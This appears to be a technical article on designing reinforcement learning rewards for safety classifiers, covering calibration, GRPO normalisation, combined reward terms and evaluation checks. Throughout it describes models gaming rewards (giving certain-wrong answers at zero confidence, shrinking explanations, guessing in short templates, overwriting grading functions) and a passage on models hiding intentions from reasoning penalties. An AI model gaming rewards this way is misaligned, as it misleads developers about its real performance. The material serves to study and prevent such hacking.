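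In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect with a logarithmic reward. In a synthetic test with known probabilities, a model trained with standard GRPO learned to state the lowest available value whenever the true probability was below one half and the highest whenever it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments as a percentage from 1 to 99. ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy at a threshold of one half was almost the same in both cases, so it would not have revealed the problem.

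Some methods reward the probability that the model gives its own sampled answer. In *SanSi*, the reward is 1 minus that probability for a correct answer and 0 minus it for a wrong one. An answer with a probability of 0.9 thus earns 0.1 if it is right and −0.9 if it is wrong. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the short derivation that connects this reward with the Brier score. If pₐ is the probability of option a, cₐ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ∇ is the change with respect to the model's parameters, the average update is

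Σₐ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)²

so training reduces the squared error. In three runs of *SanSi*, this reward gave an ECE of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training. Accuracy differed by less than one point each time.

*Narrow Decision Models* rejects reinforcement learning for its own models because, when the label is known, a program can minimise the scoring rule directly and reach the same optimum without sampling noise. This objection is fair for a classifier that gives its probability immediately, and ordinary supervised training already uses the logarithmic score as its loss. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the classifier writes its reasoning first, because nobody has to supply the correct reasoning.

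### When the model can choose what it is right about

In many experiments with scoring rules, a model answers a question and then states its confidence in that answer. If the reward depends only on how accurate the stated confidence is, the model can earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier score alone and with the logarithmic score alone. In both cases, the model's accuracy fell to practically zero, and some of its responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The paper calls this confidence reward hacking.

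Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding 1 for a correct answer and subtracting the squared error of the confidence. A model with an honest confidence of b then expects

b − b(1 − b) = b²

which rises with b, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On HotpotQA, this reward reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy slipped from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the right-or-wrong reward and 0.40 for the untrained model. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination.

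The balance between the two parts matters. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward becomes 2b² − b, which is negative whenever b is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues found that pattern on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the evidence:

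| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct answer and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answer and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correct answer and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier term made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to zero on another, so a designer cannot assume the shortcut will go unused. The logarithmic score is the worst one to combine with a correctness bonus because it has no floor, so the penalty for an honest but uncertain answer can exceed the bonus for a correct one. Damani and colleagues' proof therefore covers only bounded scoring rules. Tan and colleagues got a logarithmic score to work by reducing its weight to about 0.19, which should in theory be safe as long as the confidence stays between 1/203 and 202/203.

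A safety classifier can avoid this problem by stating the probability that the item is harmful instead of its confidence in its own verdict. The label is fixed before the classifier answers, so its answer cannot make the label easier to predict.

### A monitor trained with the Brier reward

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier this way to detect reward hacking by other models. "Harmful" here therefore means a record in which an AI system cheated, for example by overwriting the function that grades its work. The benchmark combines eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows and six categories of behaviour: style gaming, sycophancy, gaming an evaluation, exploiting the test environment, tampering with the reward, and deception. The main experiments use 5,021 items from six of the datasets.

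The main metric is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random or constant scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the items, so halving every stated probability would not change it.

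Without any training, six commercial models scored between 0.817 and 0.962. Among the five models tested on all six sources, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other sources. MALT and TRACE are sets of long records of agents using tools.

Quan and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B to answer YES or NO in a single token. For each of the six sources, they trained on the other five and tested on the one left out, repeating each run with three random seeds. Log loss in the table is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

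| Source left out | AUROC before | AUROC after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.82 | 3.71 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.49 | 2.46 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.55 | 1.37 |

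The average AUROC rose by 0.036, but it fell by 0.140 on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks whose prompts name a metric that a model can exploit. Log loss more than doubled on average. On three of the six sources, the fine-tuned model's log loss was worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The model was trained with a proper scoring rule, which makes honest probabilities the best strategy on the training data but doesn't guarantee good probabilities on a new source.

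Quan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 2,354 items from five sources, leaving out a sixth, School of Reward Hacks, where fine-tuning had done the most damage. The model wrote its reasoning and then a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program divided by 100 and scored with the Brier reward. Training used eight rollouts per prompt and did not divide by the group's standard deviation.

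| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, sources seen in training | 0.679 | 0.714 |
| AUROC, School of Reward Hacks | 0.862 | 0.879 |
| Readable outputs, School of Reward Hacks | 61.3% | 67.5% |

Neither gain in AUROC is statistically significant, and the results come from a single run with one source left out. The run avoided the drop of 0.140, but the Brier reward may not be the reason. The learning rate was a twentieth of the one used for fine-tuning, so training may have changed the model less. Quan and colleagues saw no steady drift towards extreme answers during training. But they measured the outcome by AUROC, which does not measure calibration, so the experiment does not show whether the reward made the probabilities more accurate.

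The training reward does little to answer that question. Its average stayed at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 throughout training, but a classifier that always answers 50 earns exactly 0.75 on any items, and one that is always certain and right three times out of four also averages 0.75. The AUROC rules out a constant answer here, but the reward curve alone would not. The comparison would be even harder on a set with 5% harmful items, because answering 5 every time would earn an average of 0.95.

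About a third of the outputs on School of Reward Hacks had no readable number even after training, often because the model ran out of tokens. The training program excluded these outputs from the group's average and gave them an advantage of zero, which neither rewarded nor penalised them. This removes the incentive to avoid a hard item by giving an unreadable output, but also any direct pressure to finish. A group with only one readable output also produces no update, because that output's reward equals the group's average.

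In the test, Quan and colleagues scored every unreadable output as 0.5. This affects the AUROC because a real estimate usually ranks an item better than a default does. Some of the 0.018 gain may therefore come from the six-point rise in readable outputs rather than from better estimates.

A reward of 0 for unreadable outputs would have directly pushed the model to finish its answers, but it would also have changed what the model learned first. In a group with five readable answers averaging a reward of 0.75 and three unreadable ones, the readable answers would have an average advantage of about +0.28. That is far larger than the usual difference in reward between a good probability and a slightly worse one, which is a few hundredths.

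## How classifiers have gamed rewards that were already bounded

A floor and a ceiling limit the size of the reward, but not how a classifier gets it. If the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a classifier that relies on a superficial cue gets 1 whenever the cue happens to point to the right answer, the same as a classifier that reads the policy and applies it correctly.

Suppose most fraudulent messages in the training data contain a web link and most harmless ones do not. A classifier that flags every message with a link is right on 90% of items, while one that is still learning to apply the fraud policy is right on 85%. Each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong answer earns 0, so the link rule earns an average of 0.05 more per item. The floor and ceiling do not change this, because every reward is already within them. If harmless messages in actual use often contain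 links, a classifier that has learned the link rule will raise many false alarms.

GRPO cannot distinguish the two approaches within a group either. Suppose three of eight rollouts apply the policy correctly, three rely on the link, and two reach the wrong verdict. All six correct verdicts get the same advantage, +0.58 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. To tell the two approaches apart, a designer has to score something besides the verdict, usually the explanation, and a classifier can learn to game that score too.

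### Explanations that shrank at Meta

Liu and colleagues trained moderation classifiers at Meta on three of the company's own tasks. Each classifier reads a policy and some content, such as an account's profile and recent posts, then reasons step by step before answering true or false. Some training sets had only a few hundred examples, because expert labels take months to collect.

When the reward depended only on matching the label, it soon stopped improving. In a typical run, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, often leaving an almost empty explanation followed by the verdict. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking.

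A reward for matching the label does not depend on length, so it cannot by itself explain why the text became shorter. One likely cause is that standard GRPO averages each rollout's update over its tokens. If a 50-token rollout and a 250-token rollout are both correct, each token in the shorter one gets five times the weight. This favours shorter text when most rollouts are correct. Liu and colleagues changed the normalisation to reduce this kind of length bias.

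The shorter explanations also appeared more accurate. Liu and colleagues used the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro and a specialised detector to look for claims that the policy did not support, and the error rate fell during training. They attribute most of the fall to the shorter text, which made fewer claims that could be wrong. For example, if each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, an explanation with ten claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, while an explanation with two claims has a 19% chance, even though the classifier is no more reliable.

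The kind of error depended on how training began. Classifiers that started with reinforcement learning increasingly ignored their instructions and wrote unstructured or irrelevant text. A supervised stage beforehand prevented this, but classifiers trained that way made more factual errors. They wrote well-organized arguments for the verdict that the policy did not support.

These classifiers also had the polarised scores described earlier. Averaging over four samples of reasoning raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05, and averaging over 32 did no better. On one task, another remedy raised recall at the same precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The classifier gave a first verdict, answered narrower questions (such as whether the content contained a link) and then gave a final verdict.

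### Meta's combined reward

To get longer and better reasoning, Liu and colleagues combined four terms, each with a weight of 0.25:

- accuracy, for a verdict that matches the label
- format, for reasoning and an answer in the required structure
- length, for reasoning within a target range
- rubric, for reasoning that follows the instructions and applies the policy correctly, as judged by a language model or by human annotators

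They compared three versions of the reward on one task. The brackets give the intervals they report for F1.

| Model and reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| with length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| with length and rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
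| with length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| with length and rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The full reward did best on both models. Its intervals overlap with those of the simplest reward, but the difference could still be real. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the gains are about 1.8 and 2.0 standard errors, which is borderline for each model and more convincing for the two together. The evidence for the length term alone is weaker, because adding that term left F1 unchanged on Qwen3-8B.

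Other training choices may matter more than the reward. On the same task, increasing the effective batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. In a separate experiment there, Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 0.87, so the reward comparison evidently used a weaker set-up or a harder test.

During training, the reward for the verdict levelled off early while the rubric score kept rising. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier was still learning about the task, but it could also have been learning what the judge scores highly. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards for reasoning can teach a model to imitate the surface features of reasoning, for instance by adding logical connectives. They also describe an experiment in which strong penalties for bad reasoning taught models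 to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text. The higher F1 is better evidence than the rubric score that the classifier learned the task, because it comes from labels the judge did not produce.

### Whether short reasoning is a hack

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether a classifier that stops explaining its verdicts is reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. If only the verdicts matter and they are as good as before, the classifier is just using less compute.

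It is unclear from Meta's results whether the verdicts got worse. The length term did not clearly help on both models, as it should have if short reasoning had been the main problem. At a 1% false positive rate, Chegini and colleagues' classifier even caught more harm without reasoning than with it.

If moderators read the explanations when a user appeals, though, losing them does harm even if accuracy stays the same. Explanations can also help developers notice shortcuts such as the link rule. But a long explanation only helps with this if it reflects how the classifier reached its verdict, and the tidy but unsupported arguments at Meta suggest that it often does not.

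A designer should therefore decide before training whether the explanation is part of the product. If it is not, training the classifier to answer directly saves the computation needed for reasoning and avoids a reward term it could game.

### Explanations that contradict the label

GuardAdvisor, the guard model in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, labels a prompt harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If the prompt is harmful, or harmless but likely to draw an unreliable answer, the system adds the explanation to the prompt to guide the larger model's answer. Other harmless prompts reach the larger model unchanged.

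A reward for using the same keywords as a reference answer was easy to game. In the paper's example, a user asks for places in the UK that sell alcohol without checking age. The guard model labels the request harmless, then explains that answering could enable underage drinking and would be harmful. The keyword reward depended on the label, not on whether the explanation contradicted it. In use, the system would have acted on the label, so the larger model would not have received the warning.

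The replacement is a language model that compares the output with the reference and gives a reward of 1 only if it passes every check:

- It contains exactly one valid label.
- The label matches the reference.
- The explanation supports the label.
- The explanation shares at least one substantive reason with the reference explanation.

Anything else earns 0, including an empty or generic explanation. The bounds are still 0 and 1, but fewer outputs earn a 1.

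The keyword reward rose almost to 1 within six training steps, while the judge was stricter. The published comparison covers only the rewards over those six steps. It supports the claim that the keyword reward was too easy, but it does not show how much damage a full training run would have done. The test scores also come from a language-model judge with similar instructions, so a weakness in the judge could raise both the training reward and the test score.

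### Near-perfect reward, worse verdicts

Even with the stricter reward, GuardAdvisor became less accurate on harmless test prompts when the harmless prompts used for reinforcement learning resembled those from the supervised stage. It still earned a nearly perfect training reward.

This is closer to ordinary overfitting than to fooling a judge, since the rewarded outputs were presumably right. A likely explanation is that the harmless prompts used in training differed from those used in testing. Most of the training ones came from collections of general instructions, school-style questions and mathematics problems. Most of the test ones came from sets built to test moderation, and many of those resemble harmful requests. A classifier can earn full reward on the harmless training prompts by recognising exam questions, but this does not help it with test prompts that look harmful.

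The remedy changed the data but kept the same reward. The next table shows the share of test prompts for which GuardAdvisor produced both a correct label and a consistent explanation.

| Training | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with one new dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| With seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| With seven new datasets and balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

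From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by 26 points on harmless prompts and fell by almost 12 on harmful ones. Among 1,000 prompts of which 50 are harmful, that would mean about 248 fewer false alarms and six more missed harmful prompts. This is clearly an improvement if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 50 times as bad.

### Adding several bounded terms

Yang and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums like Meta's are the usual way to combine rewards, and they warn that every added term gives the model something else to exploit. With four terms between 0 and 1, each weighted 0.25, the total also stays between 0 and 1, but very different outputs can have similar totals.

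A response with the right verdict in the correct format but no reasoning scores 0.5. A response with the wrong verdict and a plausible argument of the right length can satisfy the other three terms and score 0.75. If both appear in the same group, training favours the response with the wrong verdict.

A classifier can also trade one term for another. Suppose that it always satisfies format and length, is right on 90% of items and satisfies the rubric on 60%. Its average reward is

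0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.6) = 0.875

If accuracy falls to 80% while the rubric score rises to 75%, the average becomes 0.888, so the reward goes up even though the classifier makes twice as many mistakes.

Early in training, the easy terms can be worth more than an honest attempt at the hard ones. Suppose that a classifier tries to apply the policy but is right on only 70% of items, and satisfies format on 90%, length on 50% and the rubric on 30%. It averages 0.60. A standard paragraph of filler followed by a guess satisfies format and length every time. On a balanced set it is right half the time, so it averages

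0.25 × (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.625

Once every rollout satisfies the format and length terms, those terms cancel within each group, and only accuracy and the rubric still affect which rollouts are reinforced. An easy term then does little harm unless the behaviour that satisfies it makes the harder terms more difficult to satisfy. Filler written to satisfy the length term does this if the classifier needs that space to work out its verdict.

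### How the easier term takes over

*Multi-Reward Hacking*, by Li and colleagues, analyses a case with one main reward and one secondary reward, each 0 or 1. The model chooses between two strategies. The easy strategy always earns the secondary reward but earns the main one only by luck, with probability η. The serious strategy also earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing.

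If the combined reward treats the two terms alike, the easy strategy has the higher average by

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (reward for one term − reward for none)

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and equal weights, the easy strategy gets an average reward of 0.55 and is right 10% of the time, while the serious strategy averages 0.505 and is right 91% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up with the easy strategy from any starting point as long as η and ρ are below 1, though their proof replaces the random updates of real training with their average.

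They then trained Qwen3 models to solve math problems, with a secondary reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts, and its average answer length in tokens.

| Reward | Solved, 1.7B model | Length | Solved, 4B model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
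| Equal weights | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Reward only if both hold | 14.2% | 9 | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

With equal weights, both models learned to output only a guess in a nine-token template. Short correct solutions existed, so the two goals were compatible in principle.

The result was worse in another test, where the secondary reward was for a negative final answer, which is right for only about 5% of problems. When the two rewards had equal weights, almost every answer became negative, and the models solved 2.6% and 4.1% of the problems. In a programming test, the secondary reward was for finishing within three milliseconds, which is faster than any correct program runs. The models wrote programs that exited immediately, and the smaller model solved no problems.

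Lowering the weight on the secondary reward did not reliably help. In the test with negative answers, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked on the 4B model, which solved 61.6% of the problems, but the 1.7B model solved only 4.0%. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight rollouts are wrong and four of them are short, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether brevity is worth 0.5 or 0.1. The weight therefore has no effect when every rollout is wrong, which is more likely on hard problems.

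The brevity results fit this account. The smaller model trained on correctness alone was right in about 31% of single attempts, which would have earned it at least 0.28 with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. The model trained with those weights would have earned only about 0.24, if nearly all its answers were short, so GRPO had moved it to a strategy with a lower average reward. But leaving out the division did not prevent the collapse with equal weights, because the easy strategy can then have the higher average reward.

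These experiments used artificial secondary rewards on mathematics and programming. One difference with classifiers is that a guess between two verdicts is right half the time on a balanced set, so guessing sacrifices less accuracy. If long reasoning gives 95% accuracy and a bare guess earns the full brevity reward, guessing earns a higher average reward once the weight on brevity exceeds 0.31.

Second, a classifier often gets the verdict right in every rollout in a group. If the reward depends only on the verdict, that group produces no update. With secondary terms for length, format or the explanation, the group's update comes entirely from those terms, and the division brings it to full strength. A classifier that already gets most items right would then learn mainly from the secondary terms.

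### Multiplying terms

When a reward multiplies its terms together, a classifier that scores only on the easy terms gets no reward, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. GSPR multiplies by its format score for this reason. GuardAdvisor's judge has the same effect, since an output must pass every check.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, requiring both terms failed almost as badly as adding them. They used the smaller of the two rewards, which equals the product when both are 0 or 1. Before training, the 4B model gave a short and correct answer only 0.3% of the time. Bare guesses were right more often than that, so training reinforced guessing, and the model ended up both short and correct 20.5% of the time. The model in the table's last row managed 33.2%, so training on the product failed to find a strategy that would have earned more reward.

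A product also gives a weak signal when several terms are hard. In the earlier example of an honest beginner, with success rates of 70%, 90%, 50% and 30%, a rollout would satisfy all four terms about 9% of the time if they are independent. In 45% of groups of eight, no rollout would earn any reward.

Multiplying reward terms creates another problem if they can be negative, because the product of two penalties is a positive reward. Each term needs a floor of 0 before the designer multiplies them.

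### Making secondary terms depend on the verdict

The approach in the table's last row counts the secondary reward only when the main one is earned:

reward = main × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, a correct short answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The models wrote answers 33% and 44% shorter than when rewarded for correctness alone, and their accuracy fell by only three to five percentage points. That drop may come from groups in which every rollout is correct, since length still determines the updates for those groups.

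Li and colleagues choose the main reward automatically. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, reasoning that shortcuts require unusual behaviour. A classifier's designer will usually know that the verdict matters most and can skip this step. The method also assumes a single main reward, which would not suit a product like GuardAdvisor, where the label and the explanation both matter.

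With Meta's four terms and a λ of 1 for each secondary term, the rule gives every right verdict the same reward as Meta's sum does and gives every wrong verdict 0. The next table compares the rule with the sum and the product. All outputs in the table have the required format.

| Output | Sum | Product | Depends on verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right verdict, bad reasoning that fools the judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
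| Right verdict, no reasoning | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict, reasoning that satisfies the judge | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, no reasoning | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With the product, a right verdict without reasoning scores no better than a wrong one, which is a poor choice if verdicts matter most. With the last rule, every right verdict scores higher than every wrong one. The prescription classifier's reward is a milder version, since a wrong verdict reduces the credit for flags to a quarter.

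None of the three rules helps with the second row, because each term already has its full value. The designer needs a better judge or a separate check for that fault.

### Vetoes

A classifier can game a separate check if passing it earns a reward. Suppose a designer adds 0.25 for every explanation that does not contradict its verdict. An empty explanation contradicts nothing, so it earns the bonus. A veto avoids this by removing credit when the explanation contradicts the verdict and adding no bonus when it is consistent.

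Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, compared the two approaches for image generators. Part of their reward came from a model that predicts which images people prefer. They examined 205 failures of a trained generator and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested and drifted towards photographic images when the user had asked for another style. They then used a language model that can read images to detect both exploits.

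When a detector fires, their rule removes any positive preference score:

new score = score − max(score, 0)

A score that is already zero or negative stays as it is. If no detector fires, the score also stays the same, so a bad image gets no added reward for avoiding the exploits.

They tested this on the image model FLUX.2-dev with two preference models, their own and a public one called PickScore. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a language-model judge preferred the trained generator to the original.

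| Use of the detectors | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added as a reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto clearly did better than the added reward, and a second judge agreed. But it did no better overall than leaving the detectors out. It probably reduced the garbled text, since clean text accounted for 9% of the veto generator's wins, against 3% without the detectors. Each figure comes from one training run and from the best of five checkpoints, which Ban and colleagues chose using the same 1,000 prompts, so differences of about a point mean little.

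A veto also has to apply only where the behaviour is a fault, since a photographic style is fine if the user asked for a photograph. When the detectors applied to every prompt, the win rate fell to 55.9% with Ban and colleagues' own preference model, though it hardly changed with PickScore. Similarly, a veto on short explanations would wrongly penalise a classifier on items that need only one sentence.

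In the table of Meta's four terms, a veto on contradictory explanations could remove the rubric credit in the second row and lower the reward from 1 to 0.75, but only if the bad reasoning contradicts the verdict and the detector flags the contradiction. A classifier that judged a message by its link and then wrote a consistent, plausible explanation would keep the full reward.

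## Checking whether the trained classifier has improved

A rising reward is weak evidence that a classifier has become better at detecting harm, because exploiting a shortcut also raises the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on a small budget, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To find out what training has changed, a team has to compare the trained classifier with the version from before reinforcement learning, using labelled items that neither version was trained on.

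### Keeping the measurement separate from the reward

A training program needs a reward, a metric to report, and an extractor, the code that reads the verdict from the classifier's text. Many programs use one function for all three. A mistake in that function then raises both the reward and the reported result, so comparing them does not reveal the mistake.

If the extractor returns "harmless" whenever it finds no verdict, and 5% of items are harmful, gibberish counts as correct 95% of the time. Training may reinforce gibberish, and the reported accuracy will still be 95%.

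In a small open experiment, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on 100 school mathematics problems. The prompt asked for the final answer inside tags. One run rewarded only using the tags, one rewarded only accuracy, and one weighted accuracy at 0.7 and tag use at 0.3.

| Reward | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
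| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The format-only reward was bounded between 0 and 1, and its average reached 0.998 by step 40. By then, all the responses within almost every group received the same reward, so training had nearly stopped updating the model. Because the reward measured only format, it had never encouraged the model to stay accurate.

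The choice of extractor also affected measured accuracy. One extractor accepted the right number anywhere in the text, and 30% of the outputs it credited were wrong. Another accepted only tagged answers and missed 69% of the right ones. After training with the tag-only extractor for the reward, measured accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%. But the share of outputs in the correct format rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, so accuracy among those outputs rose only from about 24% to 30%. A separate language-model judge marked the trained model correct on 24 of 50 test problems and the untrained model correct on 23.

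The judge's test also used different decoding, always choosing the most likely next token instead of sampling. With the same extractor, that change alone raised the untrained model's accuracy from about 0.27 to 0.44. Verma recommends checking the sample size, the decoding and the extractor first when a result can't be reproduced. The experiment had one run per reward, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

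A team can guard against these errors by reading a few hundred outputs by hand and comparing the extractor's results with its own. It should also report a metric that the reward never used, measured with the decoding settings it will use in deployment.

### Checks on the training run

The training log contains the share of rollouts at the ceiling and at the floor. These shares are worth watching because loss and accuracy curves can look stable even when unanimous groups have stalled training (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the unanimous groups for a classifier that predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. At the start of reinforcement learning, all eight rollouts were right on 69.5% of items and all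 were wrong on 8.6%, which left 21.9% of items to learn from.

Many rollouts at the ceiling are a good sign if accuracy on held-out items has also risen. If it hasn't, the classifier has probably found a shortcut or memorised the training items. Many rollouts at the floor suggest that the items are too hard or that the extractor is failing.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) restores the missing updates by giving every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in its group. A classifier that always answers "harmless" would then be corrected on harmful items. But if only 5% of items are harmful, 19 groups would reinforce the "harmless" answer for every one that discouraged it, so the designer would still need class weights.

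The team next checks for constant verdicts by comparing the share of items flagged with the share that are harmful, and by counting how often all rollouts in a group agree. Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which patients would return to hospital, and 22% of patients did. Without balanced classes, it predicted a return for only 6%, so its recall was at most 27%. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.586, compared with 0.620 before reinforcement learning and 0.652 with balanced classes. One score for its explanations still rose from 0.057 to 0.080, because most of its verdicts were now negative and negative verdicts were easier to support.

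### Checks on what the classifier detects

Measuring recall by category requires a labelled test set with enough items in each category. Besides reporting the percentages, it helps to list the harmful items that the earlier version caught and the new one misses.

The team should then change the mix of harmful and harmless items. As long as the kinds of item within each class stay the same, a classifier that judges items one at a time keeps the same recall and false positive rate, but its precision changes. With 80% recall and a 4% false positive rate, precision falls from 95% on a balanced set to 17% when 1% of items are harmful.

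A classifier's stated probabilities also depend on the share of harmful items in its data. If it learned them from equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but only 5% of items in use are harmful, the team has to divide the stated odds by 19. A stated probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 19, or 32%. If the false positive rate changes, the new harmless items differ in kind from the earlier ones, as with the test prompts that GuardAdvisor wrongly flagged.

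Data from sources absent from training is a harder test for a classifier. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to recognise malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. The chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a harmless one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

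Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising the dataset's style. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The gap persisted on datasets that contained both classes, and class balancing and reweighting did not close it. These classifiers were not trained with reinforcement learning, but a reward for matching labels would favour the same shortcut. RH-Detect's fine-tuned model also lost accuracy on one source absent from its training data.

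### Checks on scores and explanations

Separate histograms of the scores for harmful and harmless items show whether adjusting the threshold can help. If 3% of harmless items score exactly 1, the maximum, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%, so it can't keep the false positive rate to 1%.

Leaving unreadable outputs out of the accuracy figure can make a worse classifier look better. Suppose a classifier gives 900 readable verdicts on 1,000 items before training, and 810 are right. After training, it gives 700, and 665 are right. Accuracy among readable outputs has risen from 90% to 95%, but the share of all items it gets right has fallen from 81% to 66.5%. The team should report both figures and check whether the unreadable outputs cluster on difficult or harmful items.

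Checking whether the classifier's explanation agrees with its verdict takes the most work, because a simple automated check misses many mismatches. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard model that weighs two possible verdicts, names a winner and then gives its label. A program can check whether the winner matches the label, and it did in 99.5% of cases. But when people read the deliberation, they found that it supported the label in only about 85% of cases.

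Even full agreement would not prove that the reasoning produced the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) resampled a guard model's reasoning and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. The model may have settled on its verdict before reasoning, although easy items would give the same result. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, scores a model's cited evidence separately from its verdict. A team can also delete the cited passage from the item. If the explanation calls a message fraudulent because it asks for a password, removing that request should usually change the verdict.

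### From symptom to change

| Symptom | Likely shortcut | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Most rollouts at the ceiling, no gain on held-out items | An easy term or a cue in the data earns full reward | Count secondary terms only when the verdict is right; replace the easy items |
| Far too few flags | Always answering "harmless" | Weight the classes equally, after any division by σ |
| Far too many flags | Always answering "harmful", or flagging every category | Charge for false alarms; calculate F1 for the expected mix |
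| Recall falls in rare categories | Never flagging an unfamiliar harm | Reward the average of category recalls; reduce the penalty for false flags there |
| High precision only on a balanced set | Flagging readily when harm is common | Set the penalties for the expected mix |
| Much worse on a new source | Recognising the style of a dataset | Probably none; vary the training data |
| Scores pile up at 0 and 1 | Claiming certainty | Use the Brier reward, without dividing by σ |
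| More unreadable outputs on hard items | Avoiding the penalty for a wrong verdict | Charge more for unreadable outputs |
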